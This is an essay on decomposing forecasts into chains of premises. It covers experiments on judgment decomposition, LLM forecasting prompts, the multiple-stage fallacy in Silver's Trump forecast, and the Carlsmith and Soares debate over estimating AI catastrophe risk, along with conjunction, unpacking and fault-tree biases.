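Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, showed that the same parts can give better or worse forecasts depending on how researchers combine them. In April 2019 they asked 96 people in Spain about three possible decisions in the next 30 days: whether the British prime minister, Theresa May, would call an election, whether the head of Coca-Cola would announce a marijuana-based drink, and whether the tennis player Rafael Nadal would enter a hard-court competition.

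Participants first gave a direct probability for each decision. They then estimated how likely success would have to be for the person to go ahead, and how likely success really was. Finally, they answered the original question again. Part of their pay depended on how accurate their forecasts were.

Suppose a participant thought May would call an election only if she had at least a 60% chance of winning, and that her real chance was 40%. The simplest rule assumes people act whenever their chance of success is above their minimum, so it gives a 0% chance of an election. A second rule divides 40 by the sum of 40 and 60, which gives 40%. A third, the multinomial logit, uses exponentials and gives 45%. A fourth also accounts for how much the participant claimed to know about the subject.

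The simplest rule gave less accurate forecasts than the direct estimates, and the other three gave more accurate ones. Those three may have done better because their forecasts stayed closer to 50%, and not because people learned anything by thinking about the parts. The multinomial logit rule only gives probabilities between 27% and 73%, so its Brier score for a forecast can't be worse than 0.53. A participant who directly answered 90% for something that did not happen would score 0.81. Gomez and colleagues observed that the recombined forecasts helped the worst forecasters and harmed the best. They could have tested this explanation by moving the direct estimates towards 50% by a similar amount and comparing the scores.

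Even the improved forecasts were poor. About half of the recombined estimates under each rule scored worse than 0.25, the score someone gets by answering 50% every time. The 96 participants' 288 forecasts also covered only three events, so a method that suited those decisions might do badly on others.

Thinking about the parts may have helped some people improve their first answers. Most participants (69%) kept their original answer, but among the answers that changed, the average Brier score improved by 0.05. Participants chose whether to revise, and no comparison group had a chance to revise without the questions about parts, so the improvement may have come from thinking again.

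### Do superforecasters gain from splitting?

Superforecasters are people whom tournament organisers selected for their record of accurate forecasts, usually on questions that resolve soon. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner popularised the term. According to Gomez and colleagues, Tetlock and Gardner consider splitting a key element of superforecasters' success, and call it "Fermitisation" after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for building rough estimates from parts.

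Their view deserves weight because Tetlock has studied these forecasters closely, but a habit that good forecasters share may not be what makes them good. They may also know more and work harder on each question. Someone who splits a question about an election may look up the polls, the rules for calling a vote and the state of each party, and that research could improve the forecast even if she never multiplied any probabilities. To test whether splitting itself helps, researchers would have to randomly assign some forecasters to split questions and others not to, and give both groups the same time and information.

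*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* proposes a small experiment of this kind. Four forecasters would spend 20 minutes on each question, with chance deciding whether they split it. They could make 70 forecasts in under six hours, but that would probably be too few. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), by Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, the Brier scores of individual forecasts by language models typically had a standard deviation of about 0.16. If people's scores varied as much, an experiment with 35 forecasts of each kind could reliably detect only a very large effect. Even an observed difference of 0.07 between the average scores would fall just short of statistical significance. Using the same questions with and without splitting would help, because much of the variation comes from some questions being harder than others.

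### Language models that forecast by parts

Language models make such experiments much easier, because researchers can put the same question to a model many times with different instructions. Schoenegger and colleagues, who include Tetlock, put 100 yes-or-no questions to four models from 2024. The outcomes became known only after the models' training data ended. The control instruction asked only for a probability, and 37 others added advice, such as to reason step by step or to start with how often similar events had happened.

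Three of the instructions involved splitting the question, one through a Fermi estimate, one into events and one by time. The table compares them with two other instructions and the control. A negative change in the Brier score means the forecasts became more accurate.

| Instruction | Change in Brier score | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 13.4 points |
| Split by time | −0.008 | 16.2 points |
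| Split into events | +0.007 | 16.7 points |
| Fermi estimate | +0.008 | 17.2 points |
| Start with the base rate | −0.011 | 15.9 points |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 points |

None of the three kinds of splitting made a statistically significant difference, and the results are precise enough to rule out a large benefit on these questions. The models' average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23. Each figure for splitting is uncertain by about 0.01 in either direction, so even splitting by time probably improved the score by no more than 0.02.

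Splitting also moved the models' forecasts further from 50%, whereas the students in the experiment by Kleinmuntz and colleagues gave less extreme answers when they split. The models had to combine the parts themselves, while the students' parts were combined mathematically. The models' forecasts were most extreme when they were told to use Bayesian reasoning, which means starting from a prior probability and updating it on the evidence. This instruction also made the forecasts significantly less accurate.

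In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues added two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, and tested a longer set of instructions written by superforecasters. These instructions told the model to give odds for the event, think of two or three related statements, give new odds for the event assuming each statement was true, and then settle on a final answer. They increased the Brier score by 0.023. This loss of accuracy was statistically significant in the main analysis, but not in a simpler one after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

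This is weak evidence against scenario splitting. The model was not instructed to estimate how probable the related statements were, or what the odds would be if they were false, so it lacked the numbers needed for a weighted average. Asking for odds may also have caused some of the harm. In the experiment by Wright and colleagues, 29 of the 36 students were better calibrated when they gave plain probabilities than when they gave odds.

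The models are also old, and newer ones may be better at choosing useful parts and combining them correctly. A model that reasons before it answers may split a question without being told to, so the control forecasts may not be purely direct estimates.

The choice of questions also matters. One was whether a French weather station would record a higher average temperature on 15 December than on 8 December, which is hard to split usefully. Another was whether four launches of SpaceX's Starship rocket would reach space in 2024, which divides naturally into four steps. The published averages combine both kinds of question, so they could hide a benefit on questions like the Starship one if splitting didn't help, or even hurt, on the others.

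## How can a chain of premises push an estimate too low?

Yudkowsky argues that errors in chains of premises mostly push the product down, whereas random errors could push it either way. In a March 2016 Facebook post, he described three mistakes behind the multiple-stage fallacy: people update too little on the assumption that earlier stages have happened, they leave out other routes to the same outcome, and they give each stage a middling probability, so adding stages lowers the estimate. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes all three points and defends the method against them.

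Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast by Nate Silver, a statistician known for predicting elections. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to pass, which Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later account of the same argument, names as "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each:

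0.5⁶ = 1/64, or about 1.6%

By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put his chance of the nomination at 74%. Yudkowsky accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable in August 2015, but he objects to the idea that Trump, after passing four stages, would still have a 50% chance of passing each of the last two.

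Market prices are an unreliable benchmark. Political Wire (2016) quotes Silver's report that bettors on the betting exchange Betfair had lowered Trump's chance from about 70% to 56% by 1 April. But even 56% is more than twice the probability implied by the six stages.

Silver later said he had made a big mistake, and gave a different explanation for it. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he thought the main problem might be that his early forecasts were educated guesses with no statistical model behind them. History suggested that Trump was an underdog, but there were too few past cases to justify such a low number. Morris (2016) adds that Silver's team had compared Trump with earlier candidates such as Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, whose campaigns failed. That comparison may explain the 2% as much as the six stages do.

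Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, point out a fault that anyone could have found in August 2015. All 17 candidates had to attract attention, survive scrutiny and collect delegates. If each had a 1/64 chance, their chances would add up to only 27%, although one of them was almost certain to win the nomination. Equal chances would have been about 6% each, and Trump was ahead in the polls.

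### Updating too little on earlier stages

The chain rule requires estimating the probability of each stage on the assumption that Trump had passed the earlier ones. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver instead judged the later stages for the Trump he expected in 2015, who would probably have dropped out by then. Even people who know the rule find it hard to follow, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing one.

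An invented forecaster shows how much this can matter. In August 2015 she thinks there is a 10% chance that Trump is a much stronger candidate than he looks. A strong Trump would have a 95% chance of passing each stage, and a weak one 45%. If she considers any stage by itself, she gets Silver's figure:

0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 45% = 50%

But every stage that Trump passes is evidence that he is strong, so the probabilities she should multiply go up.

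| Stage | Chance of passing, given the earlier stages | Chance that Trump is strong, once he has passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 19% |
| 2 | 55% | 33% |
| 3 | 62% | 51% |
| 4 | 71% | 69% |
| 5 | 79% | 82% |
| 6 | 86% | 91% |

The product is 8.1%, five times Silver's 1.6%. After Trump had passed four stages, the forecaster would give him a 68% chance of passing the last two, close to the market price. These numbers aren't evidence about the real Trump, but they show that someone can be right to give each stage 50% on its own and still get the overall probability badly wrong.

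Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, explains Silver's error in the same way. If the world has already passed one or two surprising stages on a list, they probably have a common cause that will make the later stages more likely too. In the AI case, the cause might be that a rival view of the subject is correct. Suppose a sceptic has to assume that the first three premises are true, although she doubted each of them and other people predicted them. Each surprise is evidence for those people's view, so she should move towards their figure for the fourth premise, even if she can't reproduce their reasoning and her own reasons for doubting the premise seem good.

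How far she should move depends on how surprised she was that the premise came true. If the believers gave it 95% and she gave it 80%, its truth favours their view by a factor of only 1.2. If she gave it 20%, the factor is nearly five. Premises that both sides expected to come true should therefore do little to raise her probabilities for the later ones.

There is a little evidence that people's general outlook influences their estimates for all the premises. Among the reviewers who gave their own probabilities for Carlsmith's premises, those who gave a high probability for one tended to give high probabilities for others. But there were few such reviewers, and the correlations between pairs of premises are not independent of one another. The pattern also cannot show whether the estimates were too low, since a general outlook could be too gloomy and raise them all or too relaxed and lower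 them all.

Carlsmith, whose replies appear alongside Soares's comments, agrees that common causes matter but doubts that they link everything. How hard it is to make AI safe, for example, seems to have little to do with how soon AI arrives or how well society responds. Where a common cause does exist, he would make it a premise. In Silver's case, that premise would be that Trump is a really effective campaigner, with a separate branch for worlds where he wins without being one. The invented forecaster's calculation can take this form:

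0.1 × 0.95⁶ + 0.9 × 0.45⁶ = 8.1%

This is the scenario splitting that Kleinmuntz and colleagues tested, with a chain inside each scenario.

Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post in which Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them) would work. Kaufman replies that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote to the post explained. But he accepts that it is very hard to fully take an imagined surprise into account, and he sees this as a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

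A comment under Yudkowsky's post shows how hard it is to estimate the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. Kaufman's figures for cryonics implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, one explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make revival more likely. Kaufman would have had to adjust each of his roughly 30 probabilities for every explanation of this kind.

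### Leaving out other routes

A product is too low if the outcome can also happen when one of the premises is false.

Yudkowsky did not think this mattered much in Silver's case, but it may have. Arbital notes that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight in the sixth. On that reading, the last two stages were alternatives. Trump could win a majority of delegates before the convention, or fall short and win the fight there. With a 50% chance of each, his chance from that point was:

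0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%

That is almost exactly the market price, and it needs no updating on the first four stages. We therefore can't tell from this case which of the two mistakes contributed more to the error.

The Betfair prices that Political Wire reports also implied a substantial chance that Trump would win on a later ballot. Bettors gave him a 56% chance of the nomination, and they saw a 63% chance that the convention would need more than one ballot. That left at most a 37% chance that he would win on the first ballot, so at least 19 of the 56 percentage points must have come from later ballots. Silver, however, thought those prices made little sense.

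For AI, Sienicki and Sienicki divide existential risk into two branches:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without catastrophe)

Here a catastrophe is a disaster on the scale of civilisation, and Q is the probability that humanity avoids extinction and every other permanent loss after one. Permanent loss can also occur without a catastrophe, for example through a gradual but permanent loss of control. Leaving out this possibility amounts to assuming that its probability is zero. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of 20% and Q is 75%. The probability of permanent loss following a catastrophe is then 5%. If only one in twenty of the futures without a catastrophe also ends in permanent loss, that adds 4 percentage points and nearly doubles the total.

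The product of a chain of premises leaves out any catastrophe that happens in futures where at least one premise fails. The smaller the product, the more likely those futures are. If the product is 5%, they make up the other 95% of the probability, and if about 5.3% of them end in catastrophe, the true figure is twice the product.

Carlsmith does not think his premises miss that much. The main gaps he sees are that people might build dangerous systems without strong incentives, or might fail to make AI safe even if doing so is easy. He doubts that such cases make up close to half the probability of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI. If he is right, the full probability of that kind of catastrophe is less than twice the figure he gets by multiplying his premises' probabilities. Soares puts more weight on accidental deployment, and on strange events that break one of Carlsmith's conditions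 without making the world safer.

### Middling probabilities

People are often reluctant to say 95%, especially if they have read about overconfidence. Suppose that six premises each have a true conditional probability of 95%, but a cautious judge gives each of them 85%:

0.95⁶ = 74%

0.85⁶ = 38%

She is only ten percentage points too low on each premise, but her product is about half what it should be. Longer chains require probabilities even closer to 100%. Twenty-four premises at 95% multiply to 29%. If the true probability of the whole were 90%, the judge would have to average about 99.6% per premise, and few people would dare to go that high. Yudkowsky notes that the market's 74% probability for Trump's last two stages implied something like 90% for one and 80% for the other. He says those figures would have sounded overconfident without the market.

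The same caution makes a product too high when the premises are very improbable. If six premises have true probabilities of 5% and the judge gives each 15%, her product is 729 times too large. Even one improbable premise can make the product too high. Five premises at 95% and one at 5% multiply to 3.9%, but a judge who gives them 85% and 15% gets 6.7%. So caution lowers the estimate for someone whose premises are all likely, and may raise it for someone who thinks one of them is nearly impossible. Whether it makes an AI estimate too low depends on the true probabilities, which people disagree about.

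Soares suspects that this kind of caution produced Carlsmith's answer of about 5%. A judge who tries to look reasonably uncertain will put each premise near 50%, which gives about 1/64, or 1.6%, for six premises and about 1/8, or 12.5%, for three. Carlsmith's report has a version of each length, and 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two figures. However, his three-premise version also came to about 5%, not the 12.5% that guesses of 50% would give. This counts only partly against Soares's suspicion, because Carlsmith may have chosen the numbers in one version to agree with the other.

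Soares also tried both versions himself. His quick estimates gave 77% with three premises and 69% with six. He had guessed beforehand that the longer version would come out lower, which may have influenced his numbers. Anyone can repeat the comparison. Someone who gives a premise 80% and then splits it into two equally likely steps should give each step about 89%. If they give each step 80% instead, their estimate for the premise falls to 64% without any new evidence.

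Yudkowsky warns that a sceptic who wants a low answer can keep adding stages, but an honest forecaster can also add too many by accident. Kaufman denies that he was seeking a low answer when he modelled cryonics. He wanted it to work, and before building the model he had decided how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up. But his first version had so many categories of "other" failure that together they gave a 75% chance of failing, and he later reduced them.

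### Splitting survival instead of catastrophe

Soares also objects that the answer depends on which outcome the judge splits into steps. If catastrophe needs six things to happen and she gives each a 50% chance, her estimate of catastrophe is 1/64. If she is equally cautious but starts from six things that survival needs, again giving each 50%, survival gets 1/64 and her estimate of catastrophe rises to 63/64.

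Soares gives an example with three conditions for humanity to be alive in 2070. People must have at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem of making AI safe must be fairly easy, and researchers must take it seriously and handle it competently. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. He says these are not his own numbers. Carlsmith's report includes a version worded in terms of survival, but in that version at least one thing going right is enough, so it has the same structure as the original and the same weakness.

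A related objection is that a chain ending in catastrophe encourages the judge to imagine one AI system, or one group of systems, and ask whether it would take over. But humanity is safe only once nobody is going to deploy a system that could take over, and surviving the first dangerous system does not achieve that. If this kind of safety is hard to reach, some of the premises for catastrophe deserve very high probabilities, which people are reluctant to give. If the judge instead pictures a good future in general, she will also count wars, misuse and disappointing outcomes that have nothing to do with AI seizing power toward the risk, and her estimate will be too high.

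Carlsmith replies that some claims really are conjunctive. His example is a prediction that on New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone should split that claim into parts and multiply the probabilities. He thinks the skill lies in finding how many separate parts a claim has and not adding more. For AI catastrophe, he thinks the minimum is about three: advanced AI arrives, making it safe is a real problem, and people fail to solve it and die.

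He also doubts that Soares's three conditions are all necessary, since humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or with less competent researchers if the problem turned out to be easy. Suppose people are sure to survive if all three conditions hold, and have a 40% chance if any of them fails. The probability of survival is then:

22.5% + 0.4 × 77.5% = 53.5%

The risk of catastrophe falls from 77.5% to 46.5%. Soares's example leaves out routes to survival, and a chain of premises for catastrophe may likewise leave out routes to catastrophe.

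If a set of premises is enough for an outcome, the product of their probabilities is the lowest probability the outcome can have. If every premise is necessary, the product is the highest probability it can have. The product equals the outcome's probability only when both conditions hold. Someone comparing a chain for catastrophe with a chain for survival can therefore check whether the failure of each premise would prevent the outcome. That would settle only part of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith, who differ mainly over how probable the premises are. For the same three premises, Soares's figures multiply to 77% and Carlsmith's to about 5%.

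Kaufman defends multiplication by pointing to conversion funnels, which businesses use to estimate how many people will complete a series of steps. For example, an online shop may find that 20% of visitors look at a product, 10% of those put it in their basket, and half of those pay. The shop can expect 1% of visitors to buy. Kaufman says such estimates do much better than direct guesses at the overall rate, although he gives no data.

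Funnels avoid all three of the mistakes Yudkowsky describes. The shop measures each rate only among people who completed the earlier steps, so nobody has to guess how a surprise at one step would change the later rates. Customers can pay only through the checkout, and the shop reads the rates from its records instead of choosing cautious ones. Funnels are good evidence that multiplying works when people know the conditional probabilities, but nobody can measure those probabilities for the premises about AI.

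### A ten-stage forecast for 2043

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten probabilities to estimate the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043. They define this as AI that is already in use at scale and that people can quickly train to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. The AI can cost at most $25 an hour, including training and robot bodies. They wrote the essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, whose judges gave AGI by 2043 probabilities from about 10% to 45%.

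For each stage, the last column of the table shows what the forecast would become if that stage and all earlier ones succeeded and the remaining figures stayed the same.

| Stage | Probability | Forecast after success |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 0.7% |
| AI that learns faster than humans | 40% | 1.7% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 10% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 17% |
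| Massive growth in chips and power | 46% | 38% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 54% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 60% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 86% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by depressions | 95% | 100% |

The product is 0.4%, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say is much lower than their own intuition. They admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is almost certain to give a low answer, so they check theirs for omitted routes and for probabilities that are not properly conditional. They think it has neither problem, because their stages do not assume a particular kind of algorithm and they changed several probabilities a good deal to allow for success at earlier stages. They expect a world close to transformative AGI to build chip factories much faster than we do today, but also to face more risk of war and strict regulation.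 Conditioning on earlier stages can therefore lower later probabilities as well as raise them.

If the world has already scaled up chips, power and robots by 2043, then wars and depressions probably did not stop it. The last five probabilities should therefore be much closer to 100% if the stages are taken in the printed order. According to a footnote, some stages make more sense in a different order, and the 46% for chips may already be conditional on nothing derailing production. Correcting the mistake would not produce a high forecast, because removing all five stages raises the product only to 1.1%.

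Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think a forecast above 10% needs unreasonably high probabilities, but their summary does not test for middling ones. Their ten figures have a geometric mean of 58%, and ten probabilities of 50% would multiply to 0.1%. The mean would have to be 79% for the forecast to reach 10%. Whether 79% is unreasonable depends on the stages, not on how high it sounds.

By late 2026, about a sixth of the time between the essay and its deadline has passed, so a stage can be unfinished without having failed. The early stages are the easiest to check. For the first, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders drew on several tasks that AI had not mastered, including walking, simulating a worm's nervous system and driving. They listed 31 predictions of when self-driving cars would arrive, graded 27 as too optimistic and left four undecided. Eight of the 31 came from the head of Tesla, so the 27 failures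 are not all independent.

Waymo has since expanded its driverless taxi service to several large American cities. This weakens driving as an example of a task that AI can't do, but it supports the essay's point that reliable systems take much longer than early demonstrations suggest. It also doesn't complete the first stage, because the essay says self-driving cars alone would not count as transformative AGI. On research, Sienicki and Sienicki wrote in October 2026 that AI systems already help with programming and experiments in particular settings, but that sustained self-improvement with little human direction remained uncertain.

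The running-cost stage has the lowest probability and may be the most useful to check. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the human brain performs between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations per second, and give an 80% chance that AGI will need an amount within a factor of 10,000 of that. They also think that computer hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and will improve by no more than a factor of about 100. If they are right, AI could pass this stage only by using far less computation than a brain. A system that did a skilled person's whole job for less than $25 an hour would be strong evidence that this is possible, even if it could not yet do every other job.

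Yudkowsky's test of Silver's forecast can be repeated here as each stage succeeds. If the world had the algorithms and the fast learning, the table would imply only a 1.7% chance of transformative AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders might reasonably give a higher chance, because each stage requires only that something happen by 2043. Engineers would have 15 years to cut the costs if the algorithms arrived in 2028, but only one if they arrived in 2042. Each later probability is an average over such cases, so a success well before 2043 should raise the forecast by more than the table shows.

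Using the forecast as the first premise of a chain for AI catastrophe would also leave out a route to catastrophe. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that an AI system that designed a weapon capable of killing everyone would need to do so only once. The system could be expensive to run and bad at most jobs, and the world might be nowhere near transformative AGI as they define it.

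## How do direct estimates and lists of dangers go wrong?

Someone who distrusts a long chain of premises can give a single overall estimate instead. But direct estimates have their own biases, which psychologists have studied since at least the 1970s. Several of these biases affect how people judge compound events.

In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between a gamble on a single simple event and a gamble on a series of such events. Their choices suggested that people judge a compound event to be about as probable as its parts. They overestimated the probability of conjunctions, where every event has to happen, and underestimated the probability of disjunctions, where one event is enough.

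Suppose that 90% of the marbles in a bag are red, and you draw one and put it back seven times. The chance that all seven are red is 0.9⁷, or 48%, but people who have the 90% in mind tend to guess higher. If only 10% of the marbles are red, the chance of drawing at least one red marble in seven tries is 52%, but people who have the 10% in mind tend to guess lower. Someone choosing between the two bets may therefore bet on drawing seven reds, although the other bet is more likely to win.

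This bias can make a direct estimate of AI catastrophe too high or too low, depending on how catastrophe would come about. If it needs six things to happen, each with a conditional probability of 80%, the correct figure is 26%, and a judge drawn towards 80% will overestimate it. If it could happen by any of ten independent routes with a 2% chance each, the correct figure is 18%, and a judge drawn towards 2% will underestimate it. In the second case, a judge asked about survival instead would still be too optimistic, because humanity has a 98% chance of escaping each danger but an 82% chance of escaping all ten, and the judge would be drawn towards 98%.

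### Detailed stories

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often judge a conjunction to be more probable than one of its parts, an error they called the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known problem, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

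Their experiments on forecasts are closer to the AI case. In 1982 they asked 245 students and 115 participants in a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the probabilities of events in 1983. Some people saw only an outcome, and others saw the same kind of outcome with a possible cause. The table gives the geometric means of their estimates.

| Outcome | Judges | Outcome alone | With a cause | Cause |
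|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood that drowns over 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% | A Californian earthquake |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% | Russia invades Poland |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% | Oil prices rise dramatically |

The forecasters rated the invasion and the suspension together more than three times as likely as others rated the suspension alone. Tversky and Kahneman think a plausible cause makes a story feel more likely, even though adding detail can only lower its probability.

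These results do not show which estimates were wrong. The people who read about the invasion may have estimated too high, or the others may have estimated too low because they forgot that an invasion could cause a break in relations. Likewise, if someone raises her probability of AI catastrophe from 5% to 15% after reading a detailed account of one, the account may have made her estimate too high, or she may have learned about a danger she had overlooked.

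Stories can also draw attention away from other routes to catastrophe. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probabilities by imagining scenarios will favour an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. Someone who estimates AI risk this way might overestimate the probability of one imagined takeover and underestimate the probability of a dozen accidents that she hasn't imagined.

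### Did people misunderstand the question?

The main dispute about the 1983 results is whether people reasoned badly or read the question differently from the researchers. A student who sees "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" may assume that the first means a bank teller who is not a feminist, which would make choosing the second sensible.

Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out with what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations". They changed the first statement to say that Linda is a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement, and 57% of 75 students still rated the conjunction higher. They also gave doctors a similar task about a patient's symptoms, and on average 91% ranked a pair of symptoms as more probable than the less likely of the two alone. Of the 62 doctors they asked, 60 said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the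 patient's only one.

But the error became much less common when the question was clearer. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of the students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. This fell to 25% when students were asked how many of 100 men were in each group, and to 11% when they also had to estimate how many were over 55. The researchers designed the problems to produce errors, and they say the results do not show how often people make them in general.

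The objection about Linda doesn't explain the forecasters' answers, because each forecaster saw only one version and so had no reason to read it as excluding the other. The forecasters might instead have estimated how likely a break in relations was *if* Russia invaded Poland. Tversky and Kahneman checked for this mistake in the heart-attack problem by asking another group what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack. The average answer was 59%. Students who had committed the fallacy gave an average of 45% for men who were both over 55 and had had a heart attack, so they had not simply answered the conditional question. Tversky and Kahneman think the conditional probability pulled the students' estimates up.

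Splitting a claim into premises prevents the conjunction fallacy if the judge multiplies correctly, because a product of probabilities can't be larger than the smallest of them. But the judge's estimates for the premises can still be incoherent. In the experiments in *Naive probability* (2015), people's estimates of conditional probabilities broke the rules of probability, as did their estimates of conjunctions and disjunctions.

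### Unpacking an event

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can therefore receive different probabilities. On their theory, a person who compares a hypothesis H with its alternative A judges its probability to be:

P(H rather than A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Here s is support, the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for each description. A more detailed description usually brings more evidence to mind, so people give an event a higher probability when its possible forms are listed. This is the unpacking effect. For example, people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes".

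Suppose someone asks a woman how likely an AI catastrophe is. The evidence she thinks of gives catastrophe a support of 2 and survival a support of 8, so she answers 2/10, or 20%. If the question had listed an AI takeover, an engineered pathogen, a war between automated weapons and "any other cause", the support for catastrophe might have doubled to 4, making her answer 4/12, or 33%. If the question had instead listed ways for humanity to survive, such as the four in Cappelen and colleagues' account, the support for survival might have risen to 12, making her answer 2/14, or 14%.

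The higher figure may be the better one. *Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment* describes two ways a list could raise an estimate. It could remind people of something they had forgotten, such as a hung jury when they are thinking of alternatives to a guilty verdict. It could also make the listed possibilities more prominent, even if people had already thought of them. A list that mentions pathogens may therefore improve the estimate of someone who had forgotten about them, but it gives no reason to change an estimate that already included them.

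Another explanation is that people treat the list as a hint that the researchers consider those possibilities likely. Tversky and Koehler tested this with a question that depended on each person's phone number. Someone whose number ended in 3, for example, estimated what share of couples had three children. Nobody could take a digit of their own phone number as a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

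Later experiments have found many exceptions to the unpacking effect. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (2004), Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that people's estimates of an event's probability didn't change when typical examples were listed, and fell when atypical ones were. They concluded that support theory in its existing form could not explain this. A list of AI dangers that starts with the strangest ones might therefore make readers less worried.

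Redden and Frederick (*Unpacking Unpacking*, 2011) found in six studies that describing an event in more detail often made it seem less likely, especially when people could already think of the details easily. Their explanation is that longer descriptions are harder to process, and people take this difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (*A note on superadditive probability judgment*) also found conditions in which people's probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to less than 100%.

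Giving a probability for each item on a list can also make the overall event seem less likely. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told 390 people about an infection that everyone had a 58% chance of catching from a flea bite. Some saw only this figure, some also saw a list of seven kinds of flea that carried the infection, and some saw the list with a probability for each kind, such as 8%, which added up to 58%. People who saw the separate probabilities rated the infection as less likely, although all three groups had read the same total.

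Karmarkar and Kupor suggest that people come closer to averaging small probabilities than to adding them. However, participants in that experiment answered on a scale from "Not likely at all" to "Extremely likely", so their answers measure how likely the infection felt and may not match the numbers they would have given. If people judge AI risk the same way, a writer who lists ten dangers at 2% each could reach a total of 18% and leave readers feeling that the risk is lower than if they had seen only the total.

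### Missing branches and the choice of categories

A judge who works from a list may also fail to notice what it leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts possible failures into branches. Their tree covered the reasons a car might fail to start. Its branches included a weak battery, a faulty fuel system and "all other problems".

*Fault Trees* reports a test in which experienced mechanics imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many of the failures belonged to each branch of a fault tree. Other mechanics did the same with a tree that lacked three of the main branches. If the first group assigned, for example, 40 failures to those three branches and 8 to "all other problems", the second group should have assigned 48 to "all other problems". But people were, in the article's words, "quite insensitive" to what was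 missing.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) also describes this failure to move enough probability to the "all other" branch. It tests three explanations: people do not think of the causes missing from the tree, they are unsure what the branch includes, or they trust the tree to be complete.

The same mistake could affect either kind of AI estimate. Someone who judges the risk directly after reading about one type of takeover may leave too little probability for everything else. Someone who multiplies Carlsmith's six premises may then add too small an allowance for other routes to catastrophe. But people can also overlook ways humanity might survive, so the estimate of catastrophe isn't always too low.

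*Fault Trees* also reports that people judged a branch to be more important when it appeared as two branches. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen suggest that such effects arise because people begin by giving every category on a list an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little for what they know. Their estimates therefore depend on how the list divides up the possibilities, an effect called *partition dependence*.

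A weighted average is a simple model of this. Suppose a judge's evidence supports a 10% probability of catastrophe, and her answer gives 60% of the weight to that evidence and 40% to equal shares for each listed outcome. The table shows how her total for catastrophe depends on the list of possible outcomes.

| List of outcomes | Equal share for catastrophe | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of catastrophe, one kind of survival | 50% | 26% |
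| One kind of catastrophe, four kinds of survival | 20% | 14% |
| Four kinds of catastrophe, one kind of survival | 80% | 38% |

The weights are invented, but the direction of the effect has good support from five studies by Fox and Clemen. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even top experts in decision analysis showed it. According to *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, it also persists when people give a range of probabilities instead of a single figure.

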